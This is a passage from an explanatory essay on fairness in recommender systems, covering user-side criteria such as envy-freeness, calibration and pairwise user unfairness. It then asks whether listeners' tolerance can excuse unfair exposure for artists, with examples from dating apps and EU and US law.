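The methods described so far estimate each user's receptivity, or how much worse off each added item leaves that user, and users can distort both estimates by changing their behavior. Some researchers avoid such scores by applying the same standard to every user, one that already allows for different tastes. The main proposals are envy-freeness, preference-informed fairness, calibration and pairwise user unfairness. These criteria can protect users without a measure of their tolerance, but they don't guarantee providers anything unless the platform adds a separate rule.

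### Envy-freeness

A recommender is envy-free if no user would be better served by another user's recommendations. Economists have used the idea since the 1960s to judge how land and other goods are divided. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, adapt it to recommenders and add a small margin, ε. For every pair of users m and n:

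value to m of n's recommendations ≤ value to m of m's own recommendations + ε

Suppose Nadia loves jazz and Omar loves pop. On a scale from 0 to 1, Nadia values her own list at 0.6 and Omar's at 0.2, while Omar values his own list at 0.9 and Nadia's at 0.3. Neither would gain by swapping lists, so neither envies the other, although the service satisfies Omar much better.

Two better-known standards would require a change. One would give both users the same half-and-half mix, which is worth about 0.4 to Nadia and 0.6 to Omar, less than each has now. The other would make them equally satisfied. If the catalogue contained nothing better for Nadia, the service would have to reduce Omar's satisfaction to 0.6, which helps nobody. Do and colleagues tested a strong push toward equal satisfaction on music and film data, treating estimated preferences as true. It lowered total satisfaction by 10% for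 music and 5% for films. It also created envy, because 61% of listeners and 13% of viewers would then have gained more than 0.05 from somebody else's recommendations.

Envy-freeness can also help interpret unequal treatment. Do and colleagues mention a study in which women received fewer ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men. The difference could reflect what the women wanted to see, but not if they would have been better off with the men's ads.

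### Auditing for envy

A service knows how Nadia responded to her own list, but not how she would respond to Omar's. *FairRec*, which also limits envy, assumes that the platform knows users' preferences. Do and colleagues instead propose an experiment in which the auditor sometimes shows Nadia what another user would have received in the same situation. For each user, the audit works as follows:

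1. The auditor draws up a list of other users whose recommendations might suit Nadia better.
2. The auditor tries out their recommendations and records Nadia's likes or ratings, returning to her own recommendations whenever more trials might lower her average satisfaction too much.
3. The auditor removes a user from the list once the data show, with high confidence, that their recommendations would not improve on Nadia's by more than ε.
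4. The audit ends with a finding of envy if somebody's recommendations are clearly better for Nadia than her own, or with a finding of no envy if the list is empty.

Comparing every user with every other user would take far too long on a large platform, so the auditor takes a sample. In the paper's tests, comparing 41 users with 75 others each was enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of users, no more than a tenth of other people's recommendations would bring a gain of more than 0.05. The sample would be the same size for a platform with a billion users.

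The tests used simulated users with fixed tastes. When the system created envy, the audit improved the envious users' recommendations on average because some of the lists it tried were better than their own. A real audit would need the platform's cooperation, and showing people each other's recommendations could reveal private information.

### Bad lists without envy

The simplest recommender that Do and colleagues tested gave all users the same popular items, so no user envied another's recommendations. Envy appeared with more detailed models, then declined as those models captured users' tastes better. No envy can therefore mean that a system personalises very well or that it doesn't personalise at all.

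In *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red items. If everyone gets five blue items, the red user likes none of them but has nobody to envy. Replacing one blue item with a red one in every list would give the red user an item they like, but envy-freeness doesn't require it. The Gini coefficient barely reflects the problem either, at 0.01 when the red user gets nothing they like and 0.0075 when they get one such item.

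The paper's opposite example is less convincing. Each blue user gets two blue items and three red ones, while the red user gets two red items and three blue ones. Aird and colleagues consider this perfectly fair because all 100 people like exactly two items, even though everyone envies someone. But the envy reflects a real mistake, because everyone would like three items if the blue users got the red user's list and the red user got a blue user's list.

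Envy-freeness also permits the uniform quota that reduced the relevance of user B's list by 17%. If every list must include three items from small providers, and the service chooses the best such list for each user, nobody else's list can suit B better than B's own. The quota therefore satisfies envy-freeness even though B loses more than other users do.

A provider rule that varies with taste can fail the test. Do and colleagues give an example with two users and two groups of items, where each group's exposure must be proportional to its total relevance to the user.

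| | Item 1 (group 1) | Item 2 (group 1) | Item 3 (group 2) | Item 4 (group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first user | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Value to second user | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first user's favourite item is in group 1, but group 2 has more total relevance (1.5 against 1.0), so the rule gives 60% of this user's recommendations to group 2. If the service always picks the better item in each group, these recommendations are worth an average of 0.88 to the first user. The second user's recommendations, which have the proportions reversed, would be worth 0.92 to the first user. The second user would likewise prefer the first user's recommendations, so each envies the other.

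In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do describes envy-freeness as compatible with producer-side fairness constraints. The proof covers constraints that are the same for every user, and this example shows that the result does not extend to all producer-side constraints.

### Preference-informed fairness

Envy-freeness can be too strict when people have different claims to an outcome. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a university career fair that gives each student at most one interview. We'll call three equally qualified students Irene, Jack and Karim. Irene most wants to meet employer X, Jack prefers Y, and Karim prefers Z.

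Individual fairness, an established standard, requires similar people to get similar outcomes. Because the three are equally qualified, they must have the same chance of meeting each employer, so the university can't just give them the interviews they want. Envy-freeness allows the university to do that. But suppose Lena, whose grades are much lower, also wants to meet X and gets no interview. She envies Irene, so envy-freeness forbids the result, although Kim and colleagues consider it reasonable.

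Preference-informed fairness permits both decisions. For any two people i and j, there must be an alternative outcome for i that meets two conditions:

- The alternative differs from j's outcome by no more than i and j differ in qualifications.
- Person i likes their actual outcome at least as much as the alternative.

Treating Irene the same as Jack would give her an interview with Y, but she prefers the one she has with X. Lena's qualifications differ so much from the others' that giving her no interview already satisfies the first condition.

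The result depends on how the university measures qualifications. Suppose Jack also wanted X and was certain to get it, while Irene had an 80% chance of meeting X and a 20% chance of no interview. If the two students are 0.1 apart on the university's measure, every permissible alternative gives Irene at least a 90% chance of meeting X, which she would prefer, so the university has treated her unfairly. If they are 0.2 apart, the same decision is fair.

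Listeners don't need qualifications to hear a song on a music service. If they all count as identical, the only permissible alternative to Nadia's list is an exact copy of Omar's, and preference-informed fairness becomes envy-freeness with no margin. The criterion adds something beyond envy-freeness mainly on sites for jobs or loans, where qualifications matter.

A fairness criterion that takes preferences into account can greatly improve outcomes, because individual fairness may force a site to ignore what people want. Kim and colleagues describe a site that advertises a technology job and children's toys. Under individual fairness, equally qualified parents and non-parents must see the job ad equally often, even if some of the parents would rather see toys. Taking preferences into account lets the site show those parents toys instead, but a site that wrongly guessed that mothers preferred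 toys could hide good jobs from them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately, that the available outcomes may be biased, and that the law may require equal treatment whatever people prefer.

### Calibration

A list is calibrated if it reflects the mix of items in the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a viewer who has played 70 romances and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten would contain seven romances and three action films, and these numbers would be reversed for a viewer with the opposite history.

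A recommender that aims only for accuracy may give the first viewer ten romances. In the film data that Steck used, a genre's top film was 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular romance. Suppose the top film in each genre gets 10% of the genre's plays. The viewer's chance of playing the top action film is then 0.3 × 0.10, or 3.0%, which is lower than their chance of playing the tenth romance, 0.7 × 0.10 / 2.1, or 3.3%.

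*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that the conflict between accuracy and diversity depends partly on what the list is for. If the viewer will watch only one film, and the aim is to make the best film on the list as good as possible, a mix of seven romances and three action films can be optimal, because a tenth romance is little use to someone who feels like watching an action film.

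Steck measures the mismatch between history and list with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a genre's share of the history and q is its share of the list, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. For the viewer with 70 romances and 30 action films, the scores are:

| Romances | Action films | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
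| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |

Leaving out a genre altogether is by far the worst option. A re-ranker then searches for the list with the highest value of (1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × mismatch. In Steck's test, setting λ to 0.5 reduced the average mismatch in lists of ten by 60% and lowered recall, the share of the viewers' later choices that the lists contained, by only 5%. At 0.99, mismatch fell by 92% and recall by 57%.

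Designers can calibrate other features too. The method in *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020) matches recommendations to each user's mix of popular and less popular items. Doing the same for provider size would suit both B, who likes only hits, and C, whose history is 80% items from small providers but whose list contained only 30%.

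Calibration's weakness is that it treats the user's history as the target, regardless of what shaped it. Like the listener who was shown mostly songs from a large label, a viewer who likes romance and action equally may have played 70 romances and 30 action films only because the service offered more romances. A list of seven romances and three action films then scores as perfect, while a list with five of each, which fits the viewer's taste, counts as a mismatch. As long as the viewer keeps playing the same fraction of the films offered in each genre, the history stays at 70% romance, and so does the target. Calibration keeps the recommender from making the bias worse but also preserves it.

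Steck suggests blending the viewer's history with a broader mix, such as equal shares for all genres. If the two count equally, the target becomes 60% romance. If the service then builds the next target from the viewer's new choices alone, it becomes 55%, and later targets keep moving toward an even split. A viewer who really prefers romance would also get more action films at first, though their choices would push the target back toward romance.

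Evidence from real users is limited. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed 53 papers and found that 88% relied on historical data. It found only one field test, in which calibration promoted less popular items without reducing how often people clicked on recommendations. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) has since reported that letting the target mix depend on context increased engagement with Spotify's home page, particularly with podcasts. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that studies usually report averages, so researchers know little about which users end up with worse lists.

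### Pairwise user unfairness

Do users with similar tastes get equally good recommendations? Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a score for this called pairwise user unfairness (PUF):

PUF = average over all pairs of users of (similarity × gap in recommendation quality)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much two users' past choices overlap. Suppose half of one user's recommendations are relevant but only a fifth of another's, a gap of 0.3. PUF multiplies the gap by the pair's similarity, so the pair contributes 0.24 if their similarity is 0.8 but only 0.03 if it is 0.1. PUF therefore gives little weight to even large gaps between people with little in common, who may differ in how hard it is to find relevant items for them.

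Rampisela and colleagues compared PUF with existing measures on four music, video and film datasets, using seven recommenders. In one test, they started with relevant recommendations for all users and replaced them with irrelevant ones for 10% more users at a time. Unfairness should be greatest when half the users have good lists and half have bad ones. PUF and the standard deviation of quality both followed this pattern, but the Gini coefficient and the share of envious users kept rising as more people got bad lists.

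In a second test, the researchers made users more or less alike. PUF changed, but the standard deviation, which doesn't depend on similarity, stayed the same. In a third test, they assigned the largest quality gaps either to the most similar users or to the least similar. PUF was close to zero when the least similar users had the largest gaps and clearly higher when the most similar users did. An older measure, which compares the items that similar users receive, was about 0.8 in both cases.

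These tests show that PUF responds to the two things it is meant to combine. It is less clear whether a low score means that users are treated well. On three of the four datasets, PUF tended to rate the most accurate recommenders as the least fair. On the video data, the recommender with the best PUF score found a relevant item for only about 4% of users. A recommender that gives almost everyone a useless list can score well because there are few gaps between users to measure.

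PUF can also fail to account for users with rare tastes. In the example with 99 blue users and one red user, the red user's similarity to every other user is zero, so PUF is zero when everybody gets five blue items. This omission is serious because recommenders often serve users with unusual tastes worst.

### Do these criteria make personal thresholds unnecessary?

Fairness criteria that compare users' recommendation lists can largely respect different tastes without a tolerance score. If Omar's list would suit Nadia better than her own, she has a complaint, and the service doesn't need to know how much unfairness she would put up with. Taste is also easier to observe than tolerance, because Nadia can react to Omar's songs without knowing how the service divides exposure among artists. Short or biased histories still make her taste hard to estimate, but randomised recommendations can help.

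However, the criteria don't all detect the same problems. The table covers the case where all users have an equal claim to good recommendations and the service calibrates to the feature in question.

| Situation | Envy-freeness | Preference-informed fairness | Calibration | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red user gets five blue items | Not detected | Not detected | Detected | Not detected |
| A uniform quota makes B's list 17% less relevant | Not detected | Not detected | Detected | Detected only if similar users lose less |
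| Small providers get no places because users have played only hits | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Someone also has to decide how large a departure from each standard to allow. For envy-freeness, this limit is ε, which Do and colleagues set to 0.05 in their tests. Preference-informed fairness needs a measure of how much people's qualifications differ, and calibration needs a value for λ. PUF has no natural cutoff, because the same quality gaps give a lower score when users are less alike.

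A designer could set these margins separately for each person. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe methods that give each user their own λ because people want different degrees of calibration, though they consider the value of such methods underexplored. But basing ε on how much envy each user would accept would reintroduce the tolerance score, and easy-going users would get the worst lists. Using the same margin for everyone avoids this, even if some people would have accepted a larger one.

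Fairness to providers needs a separate criterion, because if all users have played only hits and want more of them, a service can satisfy all four criteria without recommending any lesser-known artists. Calibration can restore exposure that a recommender has taken from a provider, but only up to that provider's share of users' histories. Steck leaves fairness to items for future work, and some later systems add provider fairness as a separate goal.

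A common margin for envy, ε, can be combined with such a rule. In the earlier example, a service owed small providers six places, and each place lowered the value of Ana's list by 0.1, Ben's by 0.2 and Cara's by 0.5. Suppose all three value every hit at 0.9. If Ana's list has four of the places, Ben's has two and Cara's has none, Ana and Ben would each gain 0.04 per song by switching to Cara's list. An ε of 0.05 allows this division. With an ε of 0.02 and still no places in Cara's list, Ana could take only two places and Ben one, leaving small providers three places short.

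## When is a user's tolerance a reason to permit unfairness?

A service can please all its users and still leave lesser-known artists unheard, and many of those users wouldn't mind. Whether their indifference makes this acceptable depends on who has grounds to complain.

A waiver is the act of giving up a claim. If a friend owes you ten pounds, you can cancel the debt, and the friend then does nothing wrong by keeping the money. Your brother can't cancel it for you, however relaxed he is about money. The same reasoning applies to recommenders:

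1. People can waive their own claims but not other people's.
2. A listener has a claim to a list that serves them well, and an artist has a claim to a fair share of exposure.
3. Therefore a listener's tolerance can permit the service to give that listener a worse list, but it can't permit the service to give the artist less than a fair share.

The second premise is the controversial one, because nobody has a right to an audience. But a service that controls access to millions of listeners has considerable power over the artists it carries. *Dating Apps and the Digital Sexual Sphere* (Kugelberg, 2025) starts from the principle, common in theories of justice, that institutions with significant power over people must use it in line with those people's interests. Someone who rejects this principle may also reject the artist's claim, but anyone who accepts the claim can't let the listener cancel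 it.

### A contented listener and a missing artist

Suppose Rosa gets a list of ten hits and is happy with it. She would also have enjoyed a song by Tomas, a little-known folk singer, but she doesn't mind missing it. She can waive any complaint that the list is narrower than her taste, because that loss is hers. But Tomas has also lost a place on the list, and nobody has asked whether he minds.

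Rosa's taste affects Tomas's claim in a way that her tolerance doesn't. Under a standard that makes exposure proportional to relevance, the service owes Tomas little exposure in her list if she dislikes folk music. But if she would enjoy his song and doesn't care whether he gets exposure, the service owes him as much as it would if she cared.

A single list can also be unfair to both the listener and small providers. Items from small providers made up 80% of user C's history, but only three of the items on C's list. Matching the history would take eight, so the list is too skewed toward popular items for C's taste, and small providers miss out on five places. If C doesn't mind, C has no complaint, but C can't waive the providers' claim to those places.

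The service still doesn't have to change C's list. Small providers are entitled to a fair total of exposure, but it doesn't have to come from C, so the service can find the five places on the lists of listeners who would welcome these providers. C's tolerance can therefore affect where providers get their exposure but not how much they get, so the service has to set a minimum for providers before it makes any personal adjustment. If a thousand listeners are as tolerant as C, the service has to find 5,000 places on other people's lists, and it may run out of willing listeners.

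Even a waiver of one's own claim counts only if the person knows about the claim and is free to insist on it. Most listeners don't know how their lists compare with other people's. Some of the people Holm and Sørensen interviewed stayed with a service they disliked because they would lose their playlists if they left. Kugelberg similarly argues that consent can justify a dating platform's power only if users have good enough alternatives. She cites a survey in which 24% of partnered lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans had met their partner through online dating, compared with 9% of partnered straight Americans, so some people would lose much more than others by leaving the apps.

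Artists can also waive their claims, but competition can make their consent doubtful. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, rights holders accept a lower royalty on some plays in return for more promotion. An artist may agree to this only because rivals already have.

### The case for deferring to users

A recommendation list is meant to serve the user who reads it. Rosa uses the service to hear music she likes, and she can ignore any artist without wronging them. It seems, then, that the service may ignore artists on her behalf, just as a personal shopper may buy only what the client likes without wronging the other shops.

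The comparison works for one shopper with one client, but a large music service chooses for millions of people, and its choices can determine whether an artist has any audience. The service also has its own interests, such as paying lower royalties, that no listener has asked it to pursue. Rosa's freedom to ignore Tomas therefore doesn't settle whether the service may hide him from everyone.

A second argument for deference is that fairness rules impose someone's ideal of fairness on people who may not share it. Listeners disagree about whether artists deserve equal chances or rewards in proportion to their success, and a designer who sets the standard at 20% of exposure has taken a side. Governments also make people pay for things they disagree with, but voters can remove a government, while listeners have no such power over a streaming service's fairness team.

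This is a serious objection, especially if the service presents an altered list as purely personal. It supports telling users about the rule, keeping their losses small and giving artists and listeners a say in the standard. It doesn't show that the service should let each listener decide, because that would impose the listener's ideal on the artist.

Deferring to a user's tolerance for unfairness is more plausible when only taste is at stake. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) contrasts Spotify, where favouring some artists may be just a matter of preference, with dating apps, where biases reflect a history of racism. This contrast is reasonable as a description of listeners but less convincing for the service, since a music recommender can also give female or ethnic minority artists less exposure than listeners' tastes warrant.

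### Preferences that may not deserve weight

A defender of the hit-heavy list could appeal to total preference satisfaction instead of waiver. If most people are content with the list and only a few artists lose, it seems to satisfy more preferences than any alternative. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised this kind of reasoning in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books on racial preferences in law school admissions.

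Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern how other people fare. A resident who wants their town to build a swimming pool rather than a theatre has a personal preference if they want to swim, and an external one if they never swim but think the theatre is immoral. Dworkin argued that an official who adds up preferences to justify a policy should leave out the external ones, because otherwise people's chances depend on how much others respect them.

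Suppose a playlist has room for one more song. Fifty-five listeners would enjoy a song by a woman, and 45 would enjoy one by a man. Another 20 people, who will never play the list, want men to dominate the charts. If the service counts everyone's preferences, the man's song wins by 65 to 55, and the woman's song is left out because of how people who will never hear the playlist view women.

By this test, Rosa's liking for hits can count, but her willingness to see Tomas treated unfairly cannot. A listener's wish for folk singers to do better can't count either, because Dworkin regarded counting altruistic preferences as a form of double counting. He made clear in his reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books later that year that external preferences are not bad in themselves. He thought that programmes of social justice must be judged on their merits, whatever their popularity.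 Similarly, a rule that protects artists must be justified by what the service owes them, not by a survey of listeners.

Dworkin was writing about public institutions, and a private music service may have more freedom to please its customers. His argument removes one justification for treating artists unfairly, but it does not establish which treatment is unfair.

Many preferences are hard to classify as personal or external. Dworkin's example is a white student who wants only white classmates. The preference looks personal because it concerns the student's own company, but Dworkin called such preferences "parasitic" on external ones because they often come from contempt for black people. A recommender faces the same difficulty with a listener who skips all songs by female rappers. The log of skips doesn't show whether the listener dislikes the sound or believes that women can't rap.

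Some philosophers would remove objectionable preferences before counting the rest, a step they call laundering. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) writes that some preferences are so perverse that they lose any right to our respect. A theory that counts only satisfaction can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism.

Laundering is reasonable in such extreme cases but difficult to apply to playlists. A service would have to guess why people skip songs, and it could dismiss any inconvenient preference as prejudice. Guaranteeing artists a minimum that no preference can override avoids most of these problems, because the service doesn't need to judge its listeners' motives.

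Other preferences are suspect because people have adapted to poor options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Authorities who relied on these answers would have sent help to the wrong people.

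A narrow music list is a trivial hardship by comparison, but contentment can mislead in the same way. Rosa may be happy with hits because the service has rarely offered her anything else. An artist who has never had a fair share of exposure may also stop expecting one, and an audit based on complaints would then find nothing wrong.

All tastes have causes, so a designer can't dismiss a preference just because exposure shaped it. A better test is whether the user keeps the preference after trying good alternatives. If Rosa hears a range of suitable folk songs for a month and still prefers hits, the service has no reason to second-guess her. But the test concerns only what is good for Rosa, so even a preference that passes it gives her no authority over what the service owes Tomas.

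### Racial preferences on dating apps

Dating apps are a harder case because both sides have more at stake. Few choices are as personal as choosing a partner, and people whom others filter out by race lose more than a musician whose song is left off a playlist.

In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) reviewed popular US dating and hookup platforms and argued that companies can change patterns of discrimination through design without overriding users' freedom to decide. In a news report on their work, Lefkowitz (2018) lists three of their proposals: letting users describe themselves by categories other than race, posting inclusive messages, and writing algorithms that don't discriminate.

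Philosophers disagree about whether racial preferences in dating are themselves wrong. Halwani (2022), in *Racial Sexual Desires*, argues that the three main arguments for calling people with such preferences racist all fail. Mitchell and Wells (2018), in *Race, Romantic Attraction, and Dating*, hold that nobody is justified in keeping a racially exclusive dating pool, even on grounds of attraction. Bedi (2015), in *Sexual Racism*, goes further and argues that this is a matter of social justice, because people want a loving relationship whatever their other goals, and a just society can't let racial hierarchy limit the opportunity to have one.

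Bedi supports this with data from the dating site OkCupid. Its compatibility scores, which ignored race and appearance, were about equal across racial groups, but reply rates differed. Black women and Asian men were the least likely to get messages or replies. The data show a large disadvantage but not how much of it comes from prejudice, which is what Halwani and his opponents disagree about.

A platform can decide what to do without settling that dispute. Kugelberg accepts that nobody has a duty to consider anyone else as a partner, but she argues that dating apps have duties because so many people now depend on them to meet. She notes that if an app removes its race filter, users can still reject anybody they like, but the app no longer helps them avoid seeing whole racial groups.

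One argument for keeping race filters on dating platforms is that removing them can make it harder for people to find the partners they want, as *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) acknowledges. This matters most for people from small minorities who want a partner with the same background. A platform could let them search by language, religion or culture instead, but other users could use those categories to filter by race indirectly.

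At least some of what a platform records as preference is a product of its own design, which weakens another reply, that the app merely serves desires users already have. *Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) tested this with a simulated dating site. Swiping and match scores led people to make racially biased choices even when they said they hadn't considered race, and changing the order of the information they saw significantly reduced the bias.

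An app can also apply one user's preferences to another. Kugelberg explains that if many people reject profiles of a certain kind, the algorithm learns to show similar profiles less often, even to users who don't share the preference and have not chosen to exclude anyone.

A Dutch case shows how an authority might decide when users' tolerance justifies unfairness. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) describes how users of the dating app Breeze complained of too little ethnic diversity in their suggestions. The company suspected that the cause was its algorithm, which favoured profiles with a high predicted chance of a match, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for advice. The algorithm had no data on ethnicity, but it learned from likes given by a mostly white user base.

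In September 2023, the Institute concluded that the algorithm indirectly discriminated against non-white users and that Breeze had to correct it. The Institute added that a correction would not count as favouritism, because it would only make those users' position more equal. The opinion is advisory, and the Institute did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the discrimination as necessary for making matches.

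The Institute held that users may have their preferences but an app may not amplify them. Imagine 100 profiles, 80 of white users with a 12% chance of a match and 20 of non-white users with a 10% chance. If the app shows all profiles equally often, non-white users get 20% of the exposure. If it makes exposure proportional to the chance of a match, which reproduces the preference without amplifying it, they get about 17%. If it shows only the 80 profiles with the best chances, they get none, even though their chance of a match is only two percentage points lower.

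De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute left the middle case unclear. A group that other users like less has a weaker claim to exposure if an app may reproduce preferences, but an equal claim if the app must ignore racial preferences altogether. The waiver argument supports ignoring preferences that come from prejudice, because a biased user has no more authority than a tolerant one to reduce someone else's share.

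Either view is hard to enforce because EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, so Breeze can't easily check its results. One way around this is to make recommendations mutual, so that the app shows Anna to Bram only if it also shows Bram to Anna. This limits how often popular users appear, though it doesn't guarantee that unpopular ones will appear.

### Does fairness itself differ from person to person?

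Luo and colleagues call tolerance of unfairness highly individual, but that doesn't imply that fairness is individual too. Similarly, an employer who owes two employees the same wage doesn't owe less to the one who is more willing to put up with underpayment.

Suppose two listeners get identical lists in which small artists fall 30 percentage points short of the standard. The first listener accepts a shortfall of up to 20 points and the second up to 40. If tolerance determined what is fair, only the first list would be unfair to the artists, even though both lists give them the same exposure. A service could also become fairer by attracting more tolerant users, without changing any of its lists.

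A relativist about fairness can coherently reply that there is no contradiction here, because the shortfall is unfair by one listener's standard and fair by the other's. But the disagreement alone doesn't support relativism, since people would disagree about fairness whether or not there was a correct answer. Relativism also gives a service no reason to adopt the listener's standard instead of the artist's.

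Fairness can still depend on facts about individuals. A new brand may need to be seen while an established one needs sales, so the same fair rule could apply to both and treat them differently.

Disagreement should also make designers less confident. If well-informed people still disagree about whether small artists should get 15% or 25% of exposure, a service has little basis for insisting on exactly 20%. But this uncertainty is about what artists are owed in general, so it gives no reason to set a different figure for each listener.

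### Looking beyond the user

Robin Burke, whose work on fairness to several parties underlies much of this field, argues that designers should stop treating the end user as the only person who counts. He borrows the term "post-userism" from the computing researchers Eric Baumer and Jed Brubaker. In *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism*, he imagines a recruiter whose clicks on a job site lead the system to recommend mostly men. The recruiter then sees and contacts mostly men, which counts as further evidence of what the recruiter wants. The recruiter may be perfectly satisfied, and the system succeeds by the usual measure of personalisation.

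Burke thinks such a system should limit personalisation in every recruiter's list, so that each contains some candidates from each protected group. For music, he would allow the burden to vary between listeners as long as artists get fair exposure overall. One reason for the difference is that any number of people can play the same song, whereas a job candidate may be available only briefly and to one employer. In both cases he wants the service to tell users that it is pursuing goals other than their satisfaction.

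In *Post-Userist Recommender Systems*, Burke and Sylvester (2024) extend the argument to generated media. If a recommender's only task is to satisfy its user, a feed of synthetic songs made to suit Rosa is as good as a list of songs by real musicians, and cheaper because nobody collects royalties. They conclude that recommenders should aim to build relationships between creators and audiences.

This example shows how much a measure of user satisfaction leaves out. Rosa might tolerate the disappearance of every musician from her list, but the musicians would still have lost their living. The argument will persuade only people who already think that musicians matter apart from the pleasure they give. A designer who accepts post-userism would also still have to decide how much weight to give the artists' claims and those of each other party.

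Chien and Danks (2023), in *Fairness Vs. Personalization*, object to uniform fairness for a different reason. Most definitions require equal results for similar people, but a personalised system has no reliable way to tell who is similar. People of the same race or gender have different values, and two people with identical search histories may have searched for different reasons. Comparing people's results also misses cases where the system serves everyone badly.

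Chien and Danks propose equity instead, by which they mean a baseline that everybody can reach. Their version concerns access to information. For any item c and any user, adding at most ε searches to the user's history must be enough to make

P(c | history) ≥ θ

P is the system's estimate of how likely the item is to be relevant, and θ is the level at which the user can find it. The paper's example is a user who has only ever searched for cats, types "bengal toys" and gets toys for Bengal cats. If ε is 3, three searches about dogs must be enough to bring up dog toys too. No user's history may keep them from finding other kinds of items, but users don't need equally good or equally fast results.

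Chien and Danks's proposal handles a listener's tolerance well. Rosa can keep listening to hits for as long as she likes, but the service must let her reach other music in a few searches, in case she is content only out of habit. Because ε is the same for everyone, a patient user gets the same guarantee as a demanding one. Chien and Danks don't suggest how many searches are reasonable, so someone still has to decide.

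This kind of equity helps Tomas much less. He benefits only if people look for folk music, and a service could meet the standard while recommending him to nobody. Chien and Danks reason that information is shareable, so giving it to one person takes nothing from another. That is true of a recording, but only one song at a time can hold the top place in a list.

### What the law lets customers decide

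Long before recommender systems existed, courts had to decide whether customers' preferences can excuse discrimination. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a man challenged Pan Am's policy of hiring only women as cabin attendants. The airline argued that passengers preferred women, and the trial judge ruled in its favour, accepting that women were better at reassuring nervous travellers. A US appeals court overturned the decision. It held that an airline's essential business is to transport passengers safely, and that customers' prejudices can't justify sex discrimination when the law exists largely to overcome them. Customer preference could count only if the company could not otherwise provide its main service.

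The EU Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in *Bougnaoui* (2017). After a client complained, a French software company dismissed an engineer who refused to remove her Islamic headscarf when visiting clients. The court ruled that a customer's wish not to deal with someone wearing a headscarf is not a genuine occupational requirement. But in *Achbita*, decided the same day, it ruled that a general ban on visible religious and political signs could be lawful if the employer applied it consistently in order to appear neutral to customers. Customers' wishes can therefore still influence an employer's rules indirectly.

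These judgments fit the argument from waiver, since in each case the employer relied on customers' attitudes to defeat a worker's claim. But they offer most artists little protection, because all three concern employment and discrimination law does not treat being little known as a protected characteristic. A job site that hid women because recruiters clicked on men would be much harder to defend legally than a music service that hid Tomas because Rosa liked hits.

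EU law also gives users some control over recommendations. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and why those criteria matter. If a platform offers several ways of ordering information, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each recommender.

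Article 38 has applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023, and Article 27 has applied to platforms in general, except small companies, since 17 February 2024. In October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta in summary proceedings to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to preserve that choice, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled feed.

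Neither article requires a platform to offer a fairness setting or guarantees artists and sellers a minimum of exposure. Article 27 requires a platform to disclose a provider rule if it is one of the main criteria, but doesn't require the platform to have one. The option without profiling may even hurt lesser-known artists. The simplest list that ignores a listener's history is a popularity chart, so a listener who chose this option on a music service could be shown only hits.
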